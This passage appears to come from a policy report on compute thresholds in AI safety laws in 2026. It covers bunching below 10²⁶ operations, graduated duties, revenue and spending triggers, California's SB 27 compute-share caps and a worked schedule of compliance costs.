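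According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it covers roughly what the American laws count. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks the largest Claude models may well exceed 10²⁶. If even one does, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, and keeping its other models below the line lets it avoid only the duties that apply to each of those models.

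Anthropic might have kept its models small to avoid the law, but better training methods could also explain their size. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 3 × 10²⁶ next year and 10²⁶ the year after. A developer could then release a much stronger model every year without using more compute per training run.

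The developer would still have to prefer that to using the savings for a larger run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers need it for experiments and generating training data as well as for training runs. Developers also have a reason to keep models small because smaller models are cheaper to run each time a customer uses them. In 2024 Ball mentioned a rumor that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 it served to customers by 80% to 90%.

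Three points favor efficiency over avoidance as the explanation. A developer that only wanted to escape the duties would only need to stay just under 10²⁶, not use considerably less. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework, so it had little to gain from escaping the duty to have one. According to 机器之心, it has also called since June 2026 for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which would make little sense if it were trying to stay out of the law's reach.

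None of these is conclusive. A cautious company might leave a wide margin below the threshold in case officials counted its operations differently. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for each model, and all these models came out after California passed its law, so there is no earlier group to compare them with. But the simplest reading is that Anthropic would have built much the same models without the threshold.

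### Too few models to measure bunching

Waseem used about four million tax returns to measure bunching in Pakistan. By contrast, only a handful of models are above 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

With numbers this small, a spike just below the line can appear by chance. Suppose that, on average, five models a year would take between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train if nobody responded to the line. Eight or more would still fall in that range in about 13% of years. The true chance is higher, because a few companies make most of the models and one company's decision can affect several at once.

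Developers also rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers rely on outside estimates. If these are wrong by up to a factor of two, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. A sharp spike in the number of models just below the line would then appear spread across both sides of it. If the estimates also tend to be too high, as McCandlish suggests, researchers may place models above the line that are actually below it.

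Even with perfect figures, researchers would have to estimate how many models would be near the line if it did not exist. The typical size of a training run changes from year to year, so an estimate based on last year's models could be badly wrong. And projects that developers abandoned because of the law would not appear in the data, like the home sales that vanished above $1 million.

The EU is in the best position to gather better evidence on whether developers stay below the line. Its lower tier requires them to document the compute used for training, and the Commission can ask to see that documentation. In principle, officials could therefore count models on both sides of 10²⁵, except for openly released ones below that line. Harju and colleagues used Finland's tax register to study firms that stayed below the VAT threshold. California's law would not support a similar study, because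 it gives the state no compute figures for models below 10²⁶.

Comparing developers might be more informative than a count. If companies without a safety framework kept their models smaller than similar companies that already had one, that would suggest the cost of the new duties was deterring them from building larger models. There are still very few companies to compare.

### What the line measures as technology changes

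A fixed compute line can become both too broad and too narrow. Ball predicted in 2024 that as chips became cheaper, a line at 10²⁶ would eventually cover much of the industry. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that projection relies on public estimates of compute, it may be too high, for the reason McCandlish gives.

Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer build a powerful model with less compute, and that model may fall outside the law. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a company might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it did not slow its own research. By 2030 the line could cover many ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones.

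Like a single threshold, a sliding scale based on compute would impose lighter obligations on an efficient developer than on a wasteful one whose model was no more dangerous, even if neither was trying to avoid the law. Making obligations rise gradually changes how developers respond to the compute measure, but it doesn't make compute a better guide to risk.

A threshold could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan considers it a much better guide to ability than compute, but it misses what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of abilities, compared with 149 for o3. A threshold based on loss could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

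Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for it, so a developer could make it look worse and lose almost nothing. But the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to lower its score on a broad set of ability tests. In the earlier formula, g is close to zero for loss and large for useful abilities.

Each of these laws provides a way to update its threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. In New York, the office that runs the law will recommend changes from 2028, and the agency in Illinois will do the same from 2029. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics may go out of date quickly and may be difficult to keep current.

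*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Under the California law, the department should look for a definition that lets developers tell before training whether it will cover them, is simple, and lets outsiders verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, because a developer plans the size of a run in advance and the line is a single number. It does badly on the third, since for most of 2026 outsiders didn't know that many of Anthropic's models were below the line.

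## Proposals for graduated AI duties

The American state laws put nearly all of their duties on a large company as soon as it starts to train its first model above 10²⁶ operations. A legislature that wants obligations to increase more gradually needs duties that can be imposed in degrees, which is possible for only some AI duties.

### Which duties can grow gradually

| Duty | What can vary |
|---|---|
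| Registering with a regulator | Nothing |
| Publishing a first safety framework | Very little |
| Reporting on risks | How often, from once a year to once a month |
| Outside audit | How long the auditors spend and how much they see |
| Safety spending | Any amount |
| Liability cover | Any amount |
| Use of computing power | The percentage that must, or must not, go to some purpose |

A short safety framework probably takes almost as much work as a long one, because the company must first decide how to measure danger and who can stop a release. Even a shallow first audit requires work such as choosing the auditors and giving them secure access.

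Varying how often developers report may have little effect on whether they stay below a threshold. Finnish firms clustered just below the threshold where VAT filing began, but not below the one where it went from yearly to quarterly. If AI developers behave similarly, most of the burden comes with the first report, and a legislature could ask larger developers for more frequent reports without giving them much reason to shrink. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would require one every month.

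Some duties shouldn't be divided, even where they can be. A developer that takes half the measures needed to protect its model from theft may get much less than half the protection, because a thief can exploit any weakness that remains.

Fines can also grow with a company's size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. The maximum fines in New York and Illinois are fixed, so they matter less to a company as it grows.

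### Bands of compute

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its two main compute thresholds, countries would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and prohibit larger ones.

A prohibition applies however much a developer is willing to spend, so every developer that would have trained a larger model has to stop at the upper line. Here the rule is meant to cause bunching, and the monitored band lets inspectors watch the developers closest to the ban.

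Bunching at the lower line would be less welcome, because inspectors can't see projects below it. The last section assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour and the same added value from each doubling of compute. At that price, a run of 10²² operations costs about $14,000. If monitoring cost the developer another $14,000, every project whose most profitable run would otherwise be between 10²² and about 2.7 × 10²² operations would stay below the line. Monitoring therefore has to be very cheap to work at that scale.

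The bands also work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure about its smaller training runs is bad news for such agreements, because unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

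### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) does contain tiers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June. As Restrepo (2026) explains in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the bill defines frontier models by the same 10²⁶ operations as the state laws, and its duties increase with the size of the developer:

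- Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- The very largest must also hire licensed outside organizations to assess them on a continuing basis.

This puts the most expensive duty on the companies that can best afford it. But the tiers don't phase in the duties for those companies. A very large developer would still take on every duty at once when it first trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, while a start-up that crossed the same threshold would take on the heavier duties only as it grew.

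### Levels of capability

Some developers set tiers in their own safety rules according to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Anthropic's policy at the time had numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter security at each higher level.

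Under these policies, the developer usually runs the tests that decide which level applies, so it has a motive to test lightly or to read a doubtful result in its own favor. In May 2025, however, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If a law required developers to apply stricter safeguards in such cases, they would gain much less from a score just under the line, though they would sometimes have to apply those safeguards to a model that posed no special danger.

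OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of tier. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. A developer that reached a limit before the milestone would lose money every month it waited, so it would have a reason to speed up its safety work, but also to dispute that it had reached the limit.

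### Combining triggers

California's 2025 expert report has a chapter on which developers and models a law should cover. It compares triggers based on the developer and on the model's cost, abilities and effect on the world, using much the same criteria that the California law sets for updating its own threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agree with its view that compute, combined with other measures, is for now a better trigger than the size of the developer. They suggest using compute as a first filter and tests of a model's abilities as the second. A developer just above the compute line would then pay for the tests, but would take on the heavier duties only if its model turned out to be dangerous. This makes the increase in duties at the compute line smaller and moves the rest of the increase to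 the test score, which would cost a developer more to lower because customers want capable models.

Arnold and Bernardo think that arguments about AI laws too often get stuck on whether a particular threshold burdens some group. They recommend giving small developers only some of the duties, such as reporting without the full set of tests. A law could also lift some duties for a model if, after months of use, it had not contributed to the risk those duties address. Developers who expect duties to be lifted are burdened less in the long run, so they have less reason to keep their models below the threshold.

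The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on whether a law joins its triggers with "and" or "or". If a duty applies only to developers above both a compute line and a revenue line, a developer can avoid it by limiting whichever is easier to limit, usually compute. If the duty applies above either line, the developer has to stay below both to avoid it.

Anthropic's proposal would cover models above 10²⁵ operations only if the company earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue could avoid the duties only by keeping its models below 10²⁵ operations. A start-up with a model above that threshold, no sales and an AI research budget of $1.5 billion would have to comply, although the heavier duties in the state laws would not apply to it.

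The spending test depends on the company rather than the model, an approach the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 paper favors. The largest developers can't easily escape it, because they would have to cut the research that keeps them competitive. But a company that spends $1.02 billion could escape it by trimming its budget or paying a separate firm to do some of the work.

### Revenue instead of compute

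Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue for a trigger based on revenue alone. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so stands to gain from exempting them. Their argument that training cost is hard to determine is still a good one. One company may spend $10 million refining a model that another company spent $40 million training, and it is unclear which figure the law should count. They estimate that up to 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final training run. High revenue, by contrast, indicates that a company can pay lawyers and auditors.

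Few companies would give up revenue to avoid a duty, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer may have a dangerous model before it has any customers, or may release one for free.

Where a threshold is set matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold, which they think would cover many start-ups, and a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

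California's legislators had the same worry about start-ups when they drafted SB 53, now in force. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the compute threshold, and the final law raised it to $500 million. According to Lawfare, start-ups still dispute that the $500 million threshold frees them from higher compliance burdens. That could be because companies that expect to cross the threshold have to prepare for it, or because start-ups' larger customers demand the same documents anyway.

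### Duties set as a share of compute

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Under the bill, as described in Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would cap the share that goes to building more capable systems, and the state's Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum share for reducing risks. Before imposing such a limit, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

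Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill and says it could seriously slow progress in AI capabilities, which is its purpose. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for federal speed limits on self-improving AI.

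If developers must spend a minimum share of their compute budget on reducing risks, the required amount grows with the budget, but it can still begin with a jump. Suppose a law sets the share at 10% for every developer with a compute budget of at least $1 billion. A developer that previously spent nothing on reducing risks must then spend $100 million as soon as its budget reaches $1 billion. Applying the 10% only to the part of the budget above $1 billion would remove the jump, as the British stamp duty reform did, but developers just above the threshold would then do very little of the safety work.

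Becker said that SB 27 would apply to the five labs moving fastest, so a sudden increase in duties at the threshold would matter mostly to the lab in sixth place. If the law really went by rank, that lab could not know how fast it could move without being covered, because the limit would depend on its competitors.

A cap on the share of chips used for research works differently from a minimum share for safety, because it favors companies with many customers and rewards a lab for adding chips for other uses. Suppose the cap is 20%, and two labs each use 20,000 chips to build more capable models. The first has another 80,000 chips that serve customers, so it already complies. The second has only 20,000 other chips and must cut its research to 8,000 chips. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about caps set as fractions.

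Officials would also need to measure the shares. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies log all their computing work in a database and label each job. In their example, the share of compute a lab uses for capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They argue that simple logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If 6% of all compute could still go undetected, a lab under a 20% cap could use 26% for capabilities work, nearly a third more than the law allows.

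The labels create a new line between kinds of work. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so a lab near its cap has a reason to label it safety work, much as Chilean car sellers turned cars into panel trucks. Companies can at least produce the basic figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's own division of compute as one of three measures Anthropic wants developers to publish.

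### Lines that move

Nearly all of these proposals expect their numbers to go out of date. They differ in who can change them:

| Proposal | How the line or limit can change |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | By federal rule |
| Anthropic's framework | Review at least once a year, with a later shift from compute to capability |
| SB 27 | Quarterly, by the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A federal bill on testing advanced AI | The Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition and Congress must approve it |

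The last of these comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, since a law without it may soon stop covering the systems it was meant to cover. They acknowledge that legislators hesitate because companies dislike surprises, officials might extend the law far beyond its original purpose, and a state agency may not know enough to choose a good threshold. Their remedies include scheduled reviews and a clause that limits updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

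Appenzeller and Perault doubt that any regulator could keep up. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed government approval for every model with more than a billion parameters, and two years later most commercial models were larger than that.

Moving the line can also affect when developers train their models. If officials announce in November that the line will rise from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations in January, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁵ has a reason to wait. If they announce that the line will fall, and the new line won't cover existing models, developers have a reason to finish early, just as Scottish home buyers rushed to complete their purchases before April 2015. Small, frequent changes give developers less to gain from timing a run, but unpredictable quarterly changes would make planning hard, since a large training run can take months.

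### The dispute over 10²⁵

In late 2026, the main argument in Washington was about where to set the threshold rather than what should happen at it. Anthropic (2026) published its framework in June, and a draft bill based on it leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

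David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

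AI safety advocates attacked the same draft for the opposite reason, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The same day, California legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵.

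Anthropic defends the lower threshold by arguing that models at that scale can pose catastrophic risks and that the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably keep falling. Its disclosure about the Claude models supports this, since most of those released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than ten times the proposed compute threshold and may not have exceeded it at all.

Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would cover start-ups if it were the only test. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Anthropic's published proposal also includes the revenue and spending tests, and few start-ups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. If the final bill keeps those tests, his objection applies mostly to companies that are no longer small.

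Lighter duties near the line would answer Sacks's objection only if the first duty were cheap, because he is objecting to fixed costs, which a sliding scale doesn't remove. If crossing the line cost a start-up $5 million in paperwork and legal advice, that would add more than a third to the price of a $14 million training run, however gradually the other duties increased. At $0.5 million, it would add less than 4%.

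The revenue and spending tests protect start-ups better than a sliding scale would, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A law could instead put a light duty on every developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and increase the more expensive duties with the size of the company.

### A worked schedule

Suppose any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must register and publish a short safety framework, at a cost of $0.5 million a year. Suppose also that any company that sells general-purpose models it has trained must spend 2% of its AI revenue above $100 million on independent evaluation, up to $20 million. The second duty doesn't depend on compute, so a company can't avoid it by training a smaller model.

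Only the line at 10²⁵ comes from an actual proposal. The other numbers are assumptions, and so are the cost of computing and the model of what extra compute is worth. For a company with a model above the line, the schedule works out as follows:

| AI revenue | Entry duty | Evaluation | Total as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $0 | 1.0% |
| $200 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | 1.3% |
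| $600 million | $0.5 million | $10 million | 1.8% |
| $1.1 billion | $0.5 million | $20 million | 1.9% |
| $20 billion | $0.5 million | $20 million | 0.1% |

The cost of the evaluation duty rises by $20 million over a $1 billion range of revenue. If a company keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of sales before paying that cost, a range of $40 million ($20 million divided by 0.5) would be enough to keep growth from reducing its profit, so the $1 billion range is 25 times as wide as necessary. Growth increases profit for any company that keeps more than 2 cents of each additional dollar.

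The entry duty can't be increased gradually with compute, so some developers would still limit their runs to avoid it. If each developer makes one such run a year, those whose most profitable run is between 10²⁵ and about 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations would stop at 10²⁵. If the evaluation duty also began there, a company with $1.1 billion in revenue would see its compliance costs jump by $20.5 million, and it would stop at 10²⁵ unless its most profitable run was larger than about 3.15 × 10²⁵ operations.

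Most of the improvement therefore comes from no longer tying the expensive duty to a compute threshold. Increasing the duty gradually with revenue adds less, because even a single threshold at $500 million of revenue would discourage very few companies from growing.

Evaluation has a fixed cost. A company with $101 million in revenue would owe $20,000, which is too little to buy a useful evaluation. The law could let the money build up until it reached $1 million and then require a $1 million evaluation. A company with $125 million in revenue would be evaluated every second year, and one with $150 million every year.

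Officials could check revenue against audited accounts, although a company that sells many products can dispute which sales count as AI. Attributing $50 million of sales to another product would save the company at most $1 million under a sliding scale, but could save the full $20 million under a single threshold. Estimates of compute may be off by 30%, but a developer unsure which side of 10²⁵ operations it falls on can register anyway.

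The quality of an evaluation is much harder to check than its cost. A company could pay $20 million to evaluators who never find anything. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would have evaluators rated and assigned to developers, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one. This schedule would need something similar.

It has two other weaknesses. A start-up with a dangerous model and no revenue only has to register and publish its framework, so officials would need the power to impose more duties on it. The $20 million maximum is also very little for a company that earns $20 billion. Without the maximum, that company would owe $398 million, and it isn't clear that outside evaluators could do $398 million of useful work. The legislature could instead give the largest companies further duties, as the FRONTIER Act does, and accept another notch.

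Of the assumed numbers, the entry cost has the largest effect at the compute line. If registering and writing the framework cost $5 million instead of $0.5 million, developers would avoid the whole range from 10²⁵ to almost 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Before choosing the line, a legislature could ask developers that already publish safety frameworks how much their first framework cost.
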